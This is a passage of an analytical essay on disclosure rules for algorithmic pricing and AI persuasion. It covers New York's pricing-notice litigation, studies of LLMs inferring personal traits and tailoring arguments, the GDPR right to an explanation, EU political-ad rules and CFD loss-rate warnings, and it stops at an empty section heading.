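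Judge Rakoff found the notice "plainly factual". The duty applies only when an algorithm has used personal data to set the price, so the sentence is true whenever the law requires it. The retailers replied that a literally true statement can still mislead. They cited a decision by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, about a warning that a chemical was "known" to cause cancer. That court held that "known" had a technical legal meaning that ordinary consumers would not understand. Rakoff answered that the retailers had found no such word in New York's sentence. They complained that "algorithm" and "personal data" were undefined, but not that the Act used either term in an unusual sense. He also called their predictions about how shoppers would react "entirely speculative".

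He also rejected the argument that the notice was controversial. People may disagree about whether personalised pricing is good, but a retailer that uses it can hardly deny doing so, and it remains free to defend the practice next to the notice.

The retailers have appealed. The National Retail Federation's *Brief and Special Appendix for Plaintiff-Appellant* (2026) argues that Rakoff should have let them gather evidence before he decided whether the notice was misleading. The attorney general filed a brief defending the law in February 2026, and the appeals court does not appear to have ruled yet.

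### Stating an ability as a fact

Rakoff's reasoning supports disclosures that describe what a seller has done. A law on disclosing an AI system's purpose could follow the Act's design by requiring the sentence "We have told this system to get the highest price you will accept" only from sellers who had given that instruction. The sentence would then be true whenever it appeared. The same approach would work for a sentence such as "This price used an estimate of your income".

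Statements about what a system can do are harder to defend. "This system can infer your income" might mean that it guesses your income or that it usually gets it right, and a seller could argue that readers will assume it is usually right when it only guesses. The word "known" has a similar problem. "This system is highly persuasive" is even harder to defend, because it is a judgement with no agreed threshold.

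A number from a specified test would stand a better chance. Rakoff cited an earlier decision that upheld calorie counts on restaurant menus, which are also measured results that a business would rather not print. "In a test in March, buyers paid this system $400 more than they paid our staff" reports something that happened. But a seller could object that the test used different cars or an older version of the system. If the seller also had a survey showing that readers misunderstood the figure, it would have the kind of evidence that the retailers lacked. Rakoff assumed only for the sake of argument that a literally true statement could fail the legal test, so it is uncertain how much such a survey would matter in New York. It would probably matter more in the western states, where the Ninth Circuit's decision is binding.

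The lenient test also applies only to commercial speech. A law requiring American political campaigns to print their chatbots' instructions, as the researchers did in the British experiment, would probably face a much stricter test.

Governor Kathy Hochul's veto of another New York bill in November 2026 suggests that a notice's breadth can be as much of a problem as its wording. The bill would have made generative AI platforms warn users that their output may be inaccurate, which is hard to dispute. But *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* (Campbell, 2026) reports that Hochul objected because the bill covered every system regardless of context, including artistic content that nobody expects to be factual, and so might violate free-speech protections. A notice about bargaining ability that applied only to sales would avoid this objection.

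### Whether the notice misleads

The industry's main complaint is that shoppers will read a required notice as a warning. *Why New York's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act Misses the Mark* (2025), by the technology trade group CCIA, imagines a law requiring a bakery to announce that its bagels are made with Albany tap water. The announcement would be true, but customers would wonder what was wrong with the water. Similarly, a notice that humans had set a price with a spreadsheet would make people suspect mistakes. CCIA adds that discounts based on personal data go mostly to people with lower incomes, who would lose most if the notice led retailers to offer fewer discounts.

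The retailers argue in their brief that "personal data" makes people think of their income or health, when the algorithm may have only a record that someone left a pair of shoes in her online basket. A shop that then takes $10 off the shoes has to show the same notice as one that adds $10.

One reply is that the shop is free to add its own explanation, such as "You are getting $10 off because you left these in your basket", which would tell the shopper more than the notice does. Rakoff also pointed out that giving a discount to only some customers is itself price discrimination. Even if personalised pricing lowers prices on average, the people who don't get the discount have an interest in knowing about it.

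The evidence that personalised pricing helps consumers is also weaker than the retailers suggest. Their brief cites studies of airline tickets and food delivery, but by its description, the studies compare changing prices with fixed ones, and a changing price needs no notice unless it depends on the customer's data. A background paper for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, is more relevant. It concludes that personalised pricing "often enhances consumer welfare", but pricing that often helps consumers can still leave some, such as Ben, worse off.

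Still, the complaint about bagels has some merit. In the auction experiment, "trained to play optimally" was also true, but it probably made people overestimate the machine's strength. Rakoff could dismiss the retailers' predictions as speculation, and the state did not have to show that shoppers understood the notice, so the case was decided without evidence on comprehension. Researchers could easily collect some by showing people the notice beside a discounted price, a raised price and an ordinary one, and asking whether they thought other customers were paying less.

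### Bargaining with a pricing algorithm

People who understand how an algorithm sets prices may be able to push their own price down. Porat (2024), in *Bargaining with Algorithms*, tested this with 1,207 Americans, who could buy a $10 Walmart gift card in each of up to four rounds. The algorithm set the first price at $7, then raised it by $1 after each purchase and lowered it by $1 after each refusal. Participants had a one in ten chance of receiving the result of one randomly chosen round, so their choices could earn them real money.

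Refusing a good offer can earn a buyer more under these rules. Suppose a card is worth $7 to her and the price in round 2 is $6. If she buys, she gains $1, but the price rises to $7, so she gains nothing more. If she refuses, the price falls to $5 and she can gain $2 in the next round. Refusing has no such benefit in the last round. Porat therefore waited until people's last round began to tell them it was the last, and compared them with people who still expected to continue.

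All participants knew that an algorithm set the prices and that prices might differ between people and rounds. One group also read that buying or not buying might raise or lower their next price. When asked about this, 96% answered correctly, although almost a quarter reread the text first.

| Group in round 2 | Bought the card |
|---|---|
| No disclosure, last round | 45% |
| No disclosure, third round to come | 31% |
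| No disclosure, third and fourth rounds to come | 27% |
| Disclosure, more rounds to come | 25% |

People without the disclosure had already learned to hold back. Nobody seemed to bargain in the first round, with or without the disclosure, but seeing the price move once changed how some people behaved.

Porat reports that the disclosure reduced purchases in round 2 by 20.5 percentage points, and treats this as clear evidence that it made people bargain more. But that figure compares people who had read the disclosure and expected more rounds with people who had not read it and were in their last round. Most of the gap comes from expecting more rounds. It is fairer to compare only people who expected to continue. Of these, 25% of those who had read the disclosure bought, compared with 27% or 31% of those who had not, and a difference that small could easily be due to chance. The same problem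 affects the finding that 55% of people with the disclosure refused a price at or below what the card was worth to them, compared with 24% of people without it who were in their last round.

Two other groups read the disclosure and could also control their data from round 2. One group decided before each purchase whether the algorithm could use their choice, as when accepting or rejecting cookies on a website. The other decided afterwards, as when asking a company to erase a record. If they blocked its use, the price did not change. The person who values the card at $7 could then buy it for $6, block the data and buy again at $6. She would gain $2, as much as she would by refusing the first offer, and the seller would make two sales instead of one.

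Many people understood the trick, at least partly. They let the algorithm use their choice about 80% of the time, but the same person was 14 percentage points less likely to do so after deciding to buy than after deciding not to. The effect was 20 points for erasure and 7 points for the cookie-style choice, though the 7-point effect and the difference between the two rights could both be due to chance. If the difference is real, it may be because people think more clearly about a purchase they have already made.

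In principle, data rights are a better tool than disclosure alone, because a buyer who has only the disclosure must give up a purchase to get a lower price. But the experiment does not show that data rights left people better off. In round 2, 25% and 26% of people in the two groups with data rights bought the card, about the same as with the disclosure alone. By round 4, the average prices on offer differed too little to mean much: $6.00 with neither disclosure nor rights, $5.90 with the disclosure, and $5.70 and $5.90 with the two rights.

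New York's notice is also closer to what all of Porat's participants knew than to the disclosure he tested. It mentions an algorithm and personal data, but does not tell a shopper that walking away might lower her next price. Even if it did, she would rarely be able to learn from experience, as the participants did. Porat notes that real purchases may be far apart and that real algorithms use many kinds of behaviour at once. Someone who buys a car every eight years, for example, would have repeated rounds to learn from only within a single negotiation.

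### How outsiders can check

The notice may be more useful to researchers than to shoppers, because it shows researchers which prices to investigate. Nguyen mentions reports of the notice at DoorDash, Uber and Uber Eats, and suggests comparing such prices across boroughs and postcodes, between apps and shops, and between loyalty scheme members and other customers. Journalists have already made similar comparisons on a small scale. Smalley describes how a San Francisco news site changed a web browser's location and found that people in Phoenix and the Midwest paid less for the same New York hotel rooms.

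Finding sellers who should show the notice but don't is harder. A tester could create 200 accounts, give half of them a history of buying expensive goods, and check the price of the same item from every account at the same minute. If the two halves get different prices on average and no notice appears, there is reason to question the seller. Comparing only two accounts would prove little, because companies also vary prices at random to see what sells. Equal prices would not clear the seller either, because its algorithm might respond to something the tester did not vary.

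New accounts also lack the long histories of real customers. Nguyen therefore suggests that real customers, where the law gives them the right, request the data a company has collected and inferred about them. Researchers would then check whether prices change afterwards. She also wants surveys on whether people notice and understand the disclosure.

The attorney general can investigate further than any outsider because she can ask for internal documents. When the Act took effect, her office asked the public to report missing notices, according to Insurance Journal's *New York Law Requiring Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Goes Into Effect* (2025). In January 2026 it wrote to Instacart, a grocery delivery company, after reports that shoppers were seeing different prices for identical products from the same stores. According to Proskauer's summary of the letter, the office suggested that Instacart's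 notices might not be clear enough and that some pages might have none, and it requested documents about the company's pricing experiments.

### From notices to bans

Some legislatures have since gone further than requiring disclosure. Smalley reports that by November 2026, New Jersey, Connecticut, Maryland and the city of Seattle had passed bans on personalised pricing, which critics call surveillance pricing. New York's state legislature passed a broad ban in June. On 12 November, New York's city council approved another by 44 votes to 5, with fines of up to $1,000 per violation.

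Under a ban, Ben has no notice to interpret, but discounts cause the same difficulty. The city's bill exempts "bona fide discounts and rewards that are legitimate and transparent", such as loyalty programmes and reductions for students. Somebody will have to decide whether a fare of $24, with $4 off for nearly everyone except Ben, is a bona fide discount. *Tish James vs. The Business Council on surveillance pricing* (Clark, 2026) reports that the Business Council of New York State argues the state bill, as worded, would stop companies from offering some discounts, and that the attorney general's office disputes this. On 19 November, Hochul was still deciding whether to sign the state bill.

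## Telling people what has been inferred about them

New York's notice discloses that a seller used a shopper's personal data, but not what the seller concluded from it. A fuller profile disclosure could cover the data she supplied, the traits inferred from it, and the responses predicted. The data the car buyer supplied included her remark that she starts a new job on Monday. From this, the dealer's system might infer that she has no other way of getting to work, and then predict that she will accept €14,000 if the offer expires tonight.

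She knows what she typed, but she may not know what can be inferred from it. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, by Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026), cites research in which people struggled to anticipate what a language model could infer from text. A prediction of how she will respond would be the most useful thing to disclose, because it bears directly on the price. It is also the hardest to obtain. A dealer's database may contain an estimate of her income, but a language model can exploit her hurry without writing down a prediction about it.

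### What a model can infer from ordinary text

In 2023, Staab and colleagues showed that a language model could recover traits such as location, income and education by reading someone's online posts once. In *GraphProfiler*, Khan, He and colleagues (2026) compared that method with their own newer system, running both on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The older method did slightly better on invented posts labelled with eight traits, getting 88.7% right compared with 86.7% for the new one. On the real Reddit histories of 208 people, who had written an average of 450 comments each, the new system got 80.8% right for age and 88.5% for sex. The scoring was generous, since an age range counted as correct if it contained the person's true age.

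The new system has the advantage of citing the posts behind each guess, typically about 3% of a person's history. A company could use something similar to show a customer which of her remarks led to an inference. When Khan and colleagues gave the model only the cited posts from the Reddit histories, it still got 51.9% of the traits right, compared with 7.5% for the same number of random posts. But the rest of the history evidently held further clues, so the citations would not show the customer every relevant remark.

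People tell chatbots more than they post in public. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, collected the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. They removed messages in which people stated traits such as their age, gender or religion, and had Llama 3.3, an open model from 2024, guess three traits from the rest. These percentages follow from the results they report for each group:

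| Trait | Model guessed correctly | Always guessing the most common answer |
|---|---|---|
| Country | 81% | 43% |
| Gender | 76% | 66% |
| Age bracket (out of four) | 52% | 40% |

The model was good at identifying people's country, partly because Brazilians mostly write in Portuguese. On gender and age it beat a crude guess by only 10 to 12 points. For 212 of the Indian participants, the researchers also tested traits that a seller or a campaign would pay more for. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the model scored 0.78 for education, 0.71 for religion, 0.56 for income and 0.52 for how they had voted. *When Ads Become Profiles* (2025), which tested whether models could infer people's traits from the advertisements they had been shown, also found income difficult to infer. The models got the age bracket right 41% of the time, about twice as often as a crude guess.

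A single conversation may be enough for an AI to infer personal traits. In *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026), a model inferred an average of nine traits from each of 240 conversations about mental health. Its first guess was right 76.5% of the time, and one of its first three guesses was right 94.3% of the time. However, the conversations were synthetic and may have contained clearer clues than real ones do.

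Newer models would probably score higher on most of these tests, but the errors also matter because they follow a pattern. Llama mistook 165 of the 360 women for men, often because they asked about software or finance. It guessed that about half of the Pakistanis and a quarter of the Nigerians lived in other countries, often the United States or Britain, and did not correctly judge the age of any of the 59 people aged 45 or over. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) found that six frontier models also misjudged an author's age, and that their confidence did not match their accuracy.

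Disclosing a profile is useful even when the profile is wrong. If a car dealer's system wrongly infers that a buyer is a well-paid engineer, she can correct it and perhaps get a lower price. If it wrongly infers that she is a student with no money, she can choose not to correct it.

### The right to an explanation

Article 15(1)(h) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets someone subject to an automated decision demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". In February 2025, the European Court of Justice explained what this means in a case against Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a company that rates creditworthiness.

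A mobile phone operator refused an Austrian woman, whom the Court calls CK, a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet's automated assessment rated her a poor risk. Dun & Bradstreet told her little more than that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. The information it sent her even suggested that her credit was very good. An expert appointed by a court in Vienna thought she should get far more, including the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and a list of other scores calculated by the same rule, so that she could check her own.

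In its judgment, which BAILII publishes in full, the Court of Justice held that the company must explain to CK the procedure and principles it actually applied, in a way that lets her understand which of her data it used. The court found that neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would be concise and intelligible enough, and that the system's complexity does not excuse the company from explaining. The court's press release on the ruling, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that it could be appropriate to tell her to what extent different data would have changed the result.

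This last suggestion would suit the car buyer very well. From the sentence "Without your remark about Monday, our system would have offered €13,700", she would learn both what gave her away and what it cost her. The dealer could work out the figure by replaying the negotiation a few hundred times with the remark deleted and comparing the average offers. The result would be an estimate, as a credit score is.

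The ruling also weakens the objection about trade secrets. A company that thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the disputed information to a regulator or a court, which decides how much of it the person may see. The Court rejected an Austrian law that denied access, as a general rule, whenever a trade secret was at risk. A regulator could use the same procedure to examine a negotiating system's lowest acceptable price without revealing it to buyers.

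Zaman and Garimella repeat an argument by the legal scholars Wachter and Mittelstadt that data protection law offers almost no protection against inferences. That now looks too pessimistic about access, because the Court treated CK's credit profile as personal data that she had a right to see, even though Dun & Bradstreet had generated the profile itself.

But the right to an explanation of the logic is narrower, covering only decisions that are fully automated and have legal or similarly significant effects. The law firm Arthur Cox notes that the Court reads this broadly, so that a credit score counts as a decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when dealing with the person. It is unclear whether a few hundred euros on a used car is significant enough.

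Timing is a bigger problem for the buyer, because she has to ask for the explanation and will own the car by the time it arrives. The GDPR also requires companies to give information about automated decisions without being asked, but a privacy notice written beforehand cannot list what the system will infer from the conversation.

### Explanations attached to advertisements

For years, online ads have carried links labelled "Why am I seeing this ad?", which offer an explanation while people are looking at the ad. In *Investigating Ad Transparency Mechanisms in Social Media* (2018), Andreou and colleagues audited Facebook's version by placing ads themselves and comparing the targeting criteria they had used with what Facebook told users. The explanations were often incomplete and sometimes misleading. Facebook named at most one of the attributes an advertiser had chosen, apparently the most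 common one.

An advertiser could exploit this. Suppose a lender wants to reach people who are behind on their rent. If it also specifies that they must own a smartphone, which nearly all of them do, the explanation may mention only the smartphone. That would be accurate, but people who saw the ad wouldn't learn that the lender targeted them for being behind on rent. The audit is old, but the trick would work on any explanation that gives only one of several reasons.

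The European Union's Regulation 2024/900, which has applied since 10 October 2025, asks political advertisers for much more. Each advertisement must carry a label with the sponsor's name, any election it relates to and a statement that it was targeted, if it was. If the advertiser used personal data to target people online, it must also disclose:

- which groups it targeted, and the criteria for including or excluding people
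- its goals, and why it chose those criteria
- the categories of personal data it used
- whether and how it used AI to target or deliver the advertisement
- how many people the advertisement reached, and over what period.

This is the most detailed profile disclosure in any of the rules discussed here. The advertiser has to give all of its criteria, so mentioning only the smartphone would break the law. Even so, the reader learns only about the group she belongs to. She might read that the campaign targeted renters under 35 in Lyon, but not that she had been classed as anxious about crime.

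The regulation also restricts the targeting itself. According to the European Commission's (2025) summary, advertisers need a person's explicit and separate consent to use their data for political advertising, and must have collected the data from that person. They may not profile people using sensitive data such as political opinions or ethnic origin. The requirement to collect data from the person seems to leave little room for using inferred traits.

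The rules are less clear for chatbots. The definition of political advertising covers messages spread "by any means", so a campaign chatbot like the one in the British experiment could well fall under it in the EU. But the regulation defines targeting as using personal data to address an advertisement only to certain people. A chatbot that talks to everyone and builds its arguments around whatever each person reveals does not select its audience. A regulator might argue that each tailored message is an advertisement addressed to one person. If that argument fails, the notice would not cover profiling based on what people reveal in conversation, which is the kind language models are best at.

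Europeans see few of these notices on the largest platforms because the platforms stopped selling political advertisements. Meta blamed "unworkable requirements and legal uncertainties" in *Ending Political, Electoral and Social Issue Advertising in the EU* (2025). In *An update on political advertising in the European Union*, Google complained that the definition was too broad to apply reliably and that no dependable list of local elections existed. According to AlgoSoc's *What data reveals about Meta and Google’s political ad ban* (2025), Google also deleted seven years of records of European political advertisements, so the public now knows less about them than before. The notice requirement doesn't explain all of this, because the consent rules also made the advertisements less valuable. But a detailed disclosure duty can lead companies to drop a product rather than describe it, which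 may or may not be a loss, depending on the product.

### How people react to an explanation

Companies have a reason to be selective about what they explain. In *Why Am I Seeing This Ad?* (2019), Kim, Barasz and John gave people different explanations for why they were seeing an advertisement. People accepted the use of information they had stated themselves or of their activity on the same website. They disliked being tracked across other websites and having information inferred about them. Revealing the disliked practices made the advertisements less effective, but revealing an acceptable practice on a website people trusted made them more effective.

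A company that can choose which true reason to show a customer will therefore mention the purchase she made last week and leave out the income it inferred from her postcode. Companies will disclose their inferences only if they are required to.

Monteiro and colleagues studied reactions more directly by showing 18 regular ChatGPT users what a model could infer from their own chat histories. The users rated 77.2% of the 215 inferences as accurate, though people tend to recognise themselves in vague descriptions. They were more curious than upset, and their average comfort was 4.0 out of 5. Still, 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one inference. Inferences that users found both intrusive and surprising scored lowest for comfort, at 1.74.

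The volunteers' comfort with an inference depended a good deal on who would use it. Average comfort was 3.75 when the AI company used an inference to improve its answers, 2.58 when advertisers used it, and 2.34 when an outside service used it to act on the person's behalf. A disclosure that lists the inferences but not the recipients would leave out much of what the volunteers cared about. They also wanted to correct wrong inferences and restrict the use of some correct ones. Eighteen volunteers are too few for precise figures, but the gap of more than a point between the AI company and advertisers is probably real.

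However, discomfort is a poor guide to danger. People in both studies were bothered more by inferences they had not expected than by information they had knowingly supplied, but an AI can do a lot with information people supply willingly.

### Whether noticing the tailoring protects people

Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026), in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, had 240 Americans with some investing experience rank three drug companies as long-term investments. The companies were real but unnamed, and each came with a case for and against buying its shares. Participants then discussed their ranking with GPT-5.4, which argued for one of the six possible rankings, assigned in advance regardless of the participant's views. Afterwards they ranked the companies again.

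Everyone had filled in a questionnaire about their life and values. For half of them, the AI received the answers and had to tie every reply to a concrete fact about the person, such as their job, age, income or household. The evidence about the companies was the same for both halves. Among people who got tailored arguments, 59.2% changed their ranking, compared with 35.0% of those who got untailored ones. Matching the AI's conversational style to the person's personality had no clear effect.

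Most of the extra changes were in the AI's direction. On a scale where 4 is complete disagreement, people started an average of 2.65 points away from the AI's ranking. They moved 0.98 points closer without tailoring and 1.48 points closer with it. A second measure casts some doubt on the effect of tailoring. Participants also rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to invest in each company, and the gap between the companies the AI ranked first and last shifted in the AI's favour by 27.4 points without tailoring and 27.6 points with it. The study could have missed a difference of several points, but a strong effect on people's preferences should have shown up in both measures. Tailoring may mostly have changed decisions that were already close.

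People noticed when the AI tailored its arguments to them. Those who got tailored arguments averaged 5.57 out of 7 when asked whether the AI's advice seemed tailored to them and drew on information about them, compared with 3.39 for the others. They also said the AI had influenced them more. They did not trust it any less, or think its advice any better. Rahman and colleagues conclude that people can recognise influence without resisting it.

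That is true, but the experiment can't show that noticing is useless. Testing that would require comparing people who knew about the tailoring with people who got the same tailoring and did not know. Here the tailoring was hard to miss, so there was no second group. Noticing may have halved the effect, as the purpose disclosure did for the British campaign chatbot, and the experiment would still have found an effect. The same caution applies to work by Matz and colleagues, which the paper describes. Telling people that an AI had written a message to fit their personality did not eliminate its persuasive effect, but a notice can be useful without eliminating the effect.

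The participants also did not know until afterwards that the AI's ranking had been assigned before the conversation began, which was the most important fact. A 60-year-old investor who hears that a company suits someone nearing retirement may notice that the AI is using her age and think this sensible, since age does matter when choosing investments. She would probably think differently if she knew that the AI would have used her age to argue for any of the other five rankings. The participants had in effect worked out a profile disclosure for themselves, but they had no purpose disclosure.

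Rahman and colleagues' ideal interface would state which outcome the AI is arguing for, whose goal that outcome serves, which personal facts the AI used and how those facts changed the argument. They also suggest showing an untailored version of the advice next to the tailored one, which seems especially promising because people could see what their personal details had added. Neither idea has been tested, and nobody in this experiment had money at stake. The researchers also chose companies that could defensibly be ranked in any order, so the people who changed their minds may have been no worse off.

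### When a detailed profile adds little

In other experiments, tailoring has had no effect or has backfired. Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), in *Personalized to Persuade*, told 407 people in Britain about an imaginary city that planned a flood barrier. Experts recommended setting money aside for the risks, and an AI then argued that the experts had exaggerated them. For some people, the AI framed its explanations around their job, studies or hobbies. When its tone was neutral, this framing made it less persuasive, by about 7 points on a 100-point scale of confidence in the experts. When its tone was warm, full of praise and emojis, the framing didn't make it less persuasive, but the warm, tailored AI was still no more persuasive than the neutral, untailored one. Neither the framing nor the tone detectably changed people's decisions. In every version, between 54% and 60% of those who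 had first approved the experts' budget went on to reject it.

The two experiments probably disagree because they used personal facts differently. A person's income and age affect which shares she should buy, but her love of gardening is irrelevant to a flood barrier, so an analogy with garden drainage only makes the answer longer. Yazan and colleagues suggest that this padding diluted the arguments. Once they accounted for the length and readability of the answers, the harm from tailoring was no longer statistically significant.

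Their review of earlier work shows how easy it is to overestimate the effect of tailoring. Lin and colleagues ran three experiments on political persuasion in which every chatbot tailored its answers, and personalisation looked like the most effective strategy. In a fourth experiment, they added a group that got untailored answers and found no significant difference between tailored and untailored answers. A study with 77,000 participants also found personalisation ineffective. The review also cites a study in which a personalised GPT-4 was more persuasive than human debaters, but that comparison does not show that the personal details were responsible. How developers prompt and train a model seems to matter more than personalisation.

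A long list of inferred traits could therefore alarm people more than it should. The British campaign chatbot moved people's opinions by 12.6 points without a profile of them. A notice saying "This system knows nothing about you" would have been accurate but falsely reassuring.

Bargaining is different, because a dealer can profit from a profile without persuading anyone. The car buyer would have paid up to €14,500. With only an accurate estimate of that limit, the system could have held out for €14,450 and would probably have got it, and she would have lost €450 without changing her mind about the car. Her age, religion and taste in music would have added nothing. She needs a profile disclosure to show the one or two inferences that changed her price, which a list of forty traits might well bury.

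## Loss-rate warnings in retail trading

Even a short, accurate list of the inferences that changed the car buyer's price would not tell her how people usually fare with that system. Some financial firms already have to disclose how their customers fare. Since August 2018, firms in the EU that sell contracts for difference to retail (non-professional) clients have had to state what percentage of those clients' accounts lose money.

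A contract for difference (CFD) is a bet on the price of something the client never owns, such as gold. She puts down a deposit, called margin, and gains or loses as if she had invested a much larger sum. With €500 and leverage of 20:1, she holds a €10,000 position. If gold rises by 1%, she gains €100, a fifth of her deposit. If it falls by 5%, she loses the whole deposit. Some firms used to offer leverage of up to 500:1, according to *Additional information on the agreed product intervention measures* (2018) by ESMA, the EU's securities regulator. At that level, a fall of 0.2% would lose her the whole deposit. ESMA also found that some firms act as counterparty to their clients' bets without hedging, so the firm gains what the client loses.

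### The wording and the calculation

The ESMA (2018) rule prescribes the warning's key sentence: "[X]% of retail investor accounts lose money when trading CFDs with this provider." On a web page, this sentence follows one about complexity and leverage and precedes a suggestion that readers consider whether they understand CFDs and can afford the risk. The warning's type must be at least as large as most of the surrounding text.

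Every three months, the firm recalculates the percentage of accounts that lost money over the previous 12 months. It adds up each account's gains and losses on CFDs, including open positions, and subtracts all charges. If the result is negative, the account has lost money. Suppose a client made €400 on closed trades, is down €250 on an open one and paid €180 in charges. Her total is −€30, so her account counts as a losing one. Her deposits, withdrawals and any profit on shares don't affect the result.

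Suppose a firm has 12,000 retail accounts. It leaves out 2,000 that had no open CFD during the year. Of the remaining 10,000 accounts, 7,300 lost money overall, so the firm must print 73% in its warning. An account that breaks even counts as profitable.

A firm with no record for the past year instead had to use a standard warning that 74% to 89% of retail accounts lose money. ESMA took this range from studies by national regulators. Many firms now publish lower figures. Pound Sterling Live's *Even at Major UK Brokers, Most CFD Accounts Lost Money, Report Finds* gives a comparison site's figures of about 68% at IG and CMC Markets, 76% at Plus500 and over 81% at Swissquote.

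ESMA's rule was temporary, and national regulators replaced it with their own. Germany's BaFin and Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) both kept the warning. The rules are still spreading to new products. France has amended its 2019 decision on CFDs, which now reportedly covers crypto perpetual futures (LeapRate, *AMF extends retail CFD rules to crypto perpetuals*, 2026).

### Results instead of methods

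The warning gives the percentage of clients who lose money and leaves out the firm's skill, its software and how it sets prices. This is a strength, because the percentage includes losses from high charges, bad luck, an addictive app or the firm's own trading against its clients, and nobody has to work out which of these is the cause. A broker also can't lower its loss rate by rewording anything, whereas a campaign can replace "persuade" with "inform" in its chatbot's instructions.

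The percentage may reflect a firm's clients as much as the firm itself, which weakens it as a comparison between firms. Swissquote's clients may take bigger risks than IG's, or trade different things. One respondent to the FCA's consultation complained that the figure would distort competition by suggesting that firms were responsible for results that came from the market. Published results for surgeons raise the same difficulty, since some surgeons operate on sicker patients. The objection matters less to someone deciding whether to trade CFDs at all, who can compare the percentage with keeping the money in the bank and losing nothing. At all four of these firms, most accounts lost money.

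### What the percentage leaves out

The warning gives only the percentage of clients who lose money, so a firm where 60% of clients lose €10,000 each has a more reassuring warning than a firm where 80% lose €100 each. Average losses per client in the national studies ranged from €1,600 to €29,000, and a reader can't tell from the warning which end of that range her firm is closer to. One respondent to the consultation summarised in the FCA's *Restricting contract for difference products sold to retail clients* (2019) suggested disclosing the average loss, or the whole distribution of profits and losses. The FCA kept the percentage, saying it had seen no evidence for changing its view.

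The percentage of losing accounts is also a poor measure of whether clients are becoming safer. If every client made the same trades with half the leverage, each gain and loss would roughly halve, but most losing accounts would still lose money. Something close to this happened in Britain, where the FCA credited new leverage limits with reducing clients' losses by £77 million in three months, while accepting that the share of losing accounts might not improve.

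Readers can also accept the figure but decide that it does not apply to them. If 73% of accounts lose money, anyone who opens an account presumably expects to be among the other 27%. A confident client might even take the figure as a sign that other clients are easy to beat, although she is not betting against them.

Finally, a firm can change who is counted. The calculation covers only retail accounts with that provider, so clients drop out of it if they become "professional" clients or move to an affiliate abroad. Suppose the hypothetical firm moves 1,000 of its most active clients, of whom 900 are losing money. It now has 6,400 losing accounts out of 9,000, so the figure in its warning falls from 73% to 71% even though clients' losses haven't changed. The clients who moved may well account for most of the money lost.

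Firms have a stronger motive than avoiding the warning to move clients outside the retail rules, because those clients also escape the leverage limits. ESMA's renewal decision of October 2018, reprinted in LeapRate's *ESMA admits* (2018), recorded a rise in clients treated as professional at their own request and noted that some firms were advertising the option. In a later warning, the FCA was concerned that some firms were using high-pressure techniques to get clients to claim professional status, and that others were redirecting clients to affiliates in countries with weaker protections.

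### Whether the warning reduced losses

The warning was one of five measures that ESMA introduced on the same day. The others were:

- limits on leverage, from 30:1 for major currencies down to 2:1 for cryptocurrencies
- a duty to close a client's positions once her funds fall below half of the required margin
- a guarantee that she can't lose more than the money in her account
- a ban on bonuses and other inducements to trade.

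Comparing results before and after that day therefore can't show what effect the warning had. The early results were also mixed. According to LeapRate's reprint, national regulators reported fewer accounts, less trading and fewer forced closures in August 2018 than in August 2017, but also a slightly smaller share of profitable accounts. ESMA attributed the smaller share mainly to the cryptocurrency boom of 2017, which had made that August unusually profitable.

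The FCA forecast that the package would save British clients between £267 million and £451 million a year. It attributed £259 million to £443 million of this to the leverage limits and £6 million to the guarantee against negative balances, which leaves about £2 million for everything else, including the warning. The FCA may have had no good way to value the warning, but it evidently did not need the warning to justify the package.

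Australia is the best comparison, because its regulator, ASIC, introduced the other four measures in March 2021 without a loss-rate warning. *Extension of the CFD product intervention order* (ASIC, 2021) reports that 50% of retail accounts lost money in the next three months, compared with a quarterly average of 64% in the year before. Among wholesale clients, whom the order did not cover, the share stayed at about 63%, so a calmer market is unlikely to explain the change. Over the first six months, retail clients' net losses averaged A$33 million a quarter, down 91% from A$372 million (ASIC, 2022).

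Some of that fall came from clients leaving, many of them foreigners, and it has since partly reversed. *ASIC Proposes 10-Year CFD Order Extension to 2037* (Hobart, 2026) reports losses of over A$458 million for the latest 12 months, or about A$115 million a quarter. If the totals are comparable, that is more than three times the early figure but still about 70% below the level before the order. Australia therefore achieved a large reduction in losses without the warning. A warning might have reduced them further, but the European figures give little reason to expect much.

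The Australian result also complicates the point about leverage, because the share of losing accounts did fall there. This is probably partly because forced closures, which turn a temporary dip into a permanent loss, fell by 85% once clients had less leverage.

There is better evidence that warnings help people understand the risk. Mullett, Smart and Stewart (2018), in *The Effect of Risk Warning Content for Contract for Difference Products*, showed British internet users an advertisement and a web page for a fictional CFD, each with either the existing kind of warning or a proposed new one. The new warning on the web page improved people's accuracy on two of three measures of understanding. In the advertisement, which looked like a tweet, it improved accuracy on only one measure, and seemed to add nothing on that measure if the web page already had the new warning. The old and new warnings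 may have differed in more than the loss percentage, so the percentage may not explain all of the improvement.

A later online experiment for the FCA, *Behaviourally informed risk warnings*, covered high-risk investments in general and found that more prominent and informative warnings significantly improved comprehension. Several firms had objected to the FCA's plan to put the CFD warning at the top of the page, and two wanted it at the bottom, which suggests that they also expected prominence to matter.

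Neither experiment shows that people who understood the risk went on to lose less money. In its *Multi-firm review of contracts for difference providers’ provision of price and value* (2025), six years after the British rules took effect, the FCA was still concerned that firms were selling CFDs to people who did not fully understand them. It also found that firms did not fully disclose their charges for holding positions overnight. The loss rate reflects those charges, but a client who reads only the percentage can't see that a cheaper firm or a shorter bet might have left her in profit.

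ESMA went further than disclosure when it thought a product was bad enough. On the day it adopted the CFD rules, it banned the sale of binary options to retail clients, although a loss-rate warning would have been just as easy to write for these products. Binary options are all-or-nothing bets on a price, and clients can expect to lose money on them on average.

### The same odds as a return or a loss

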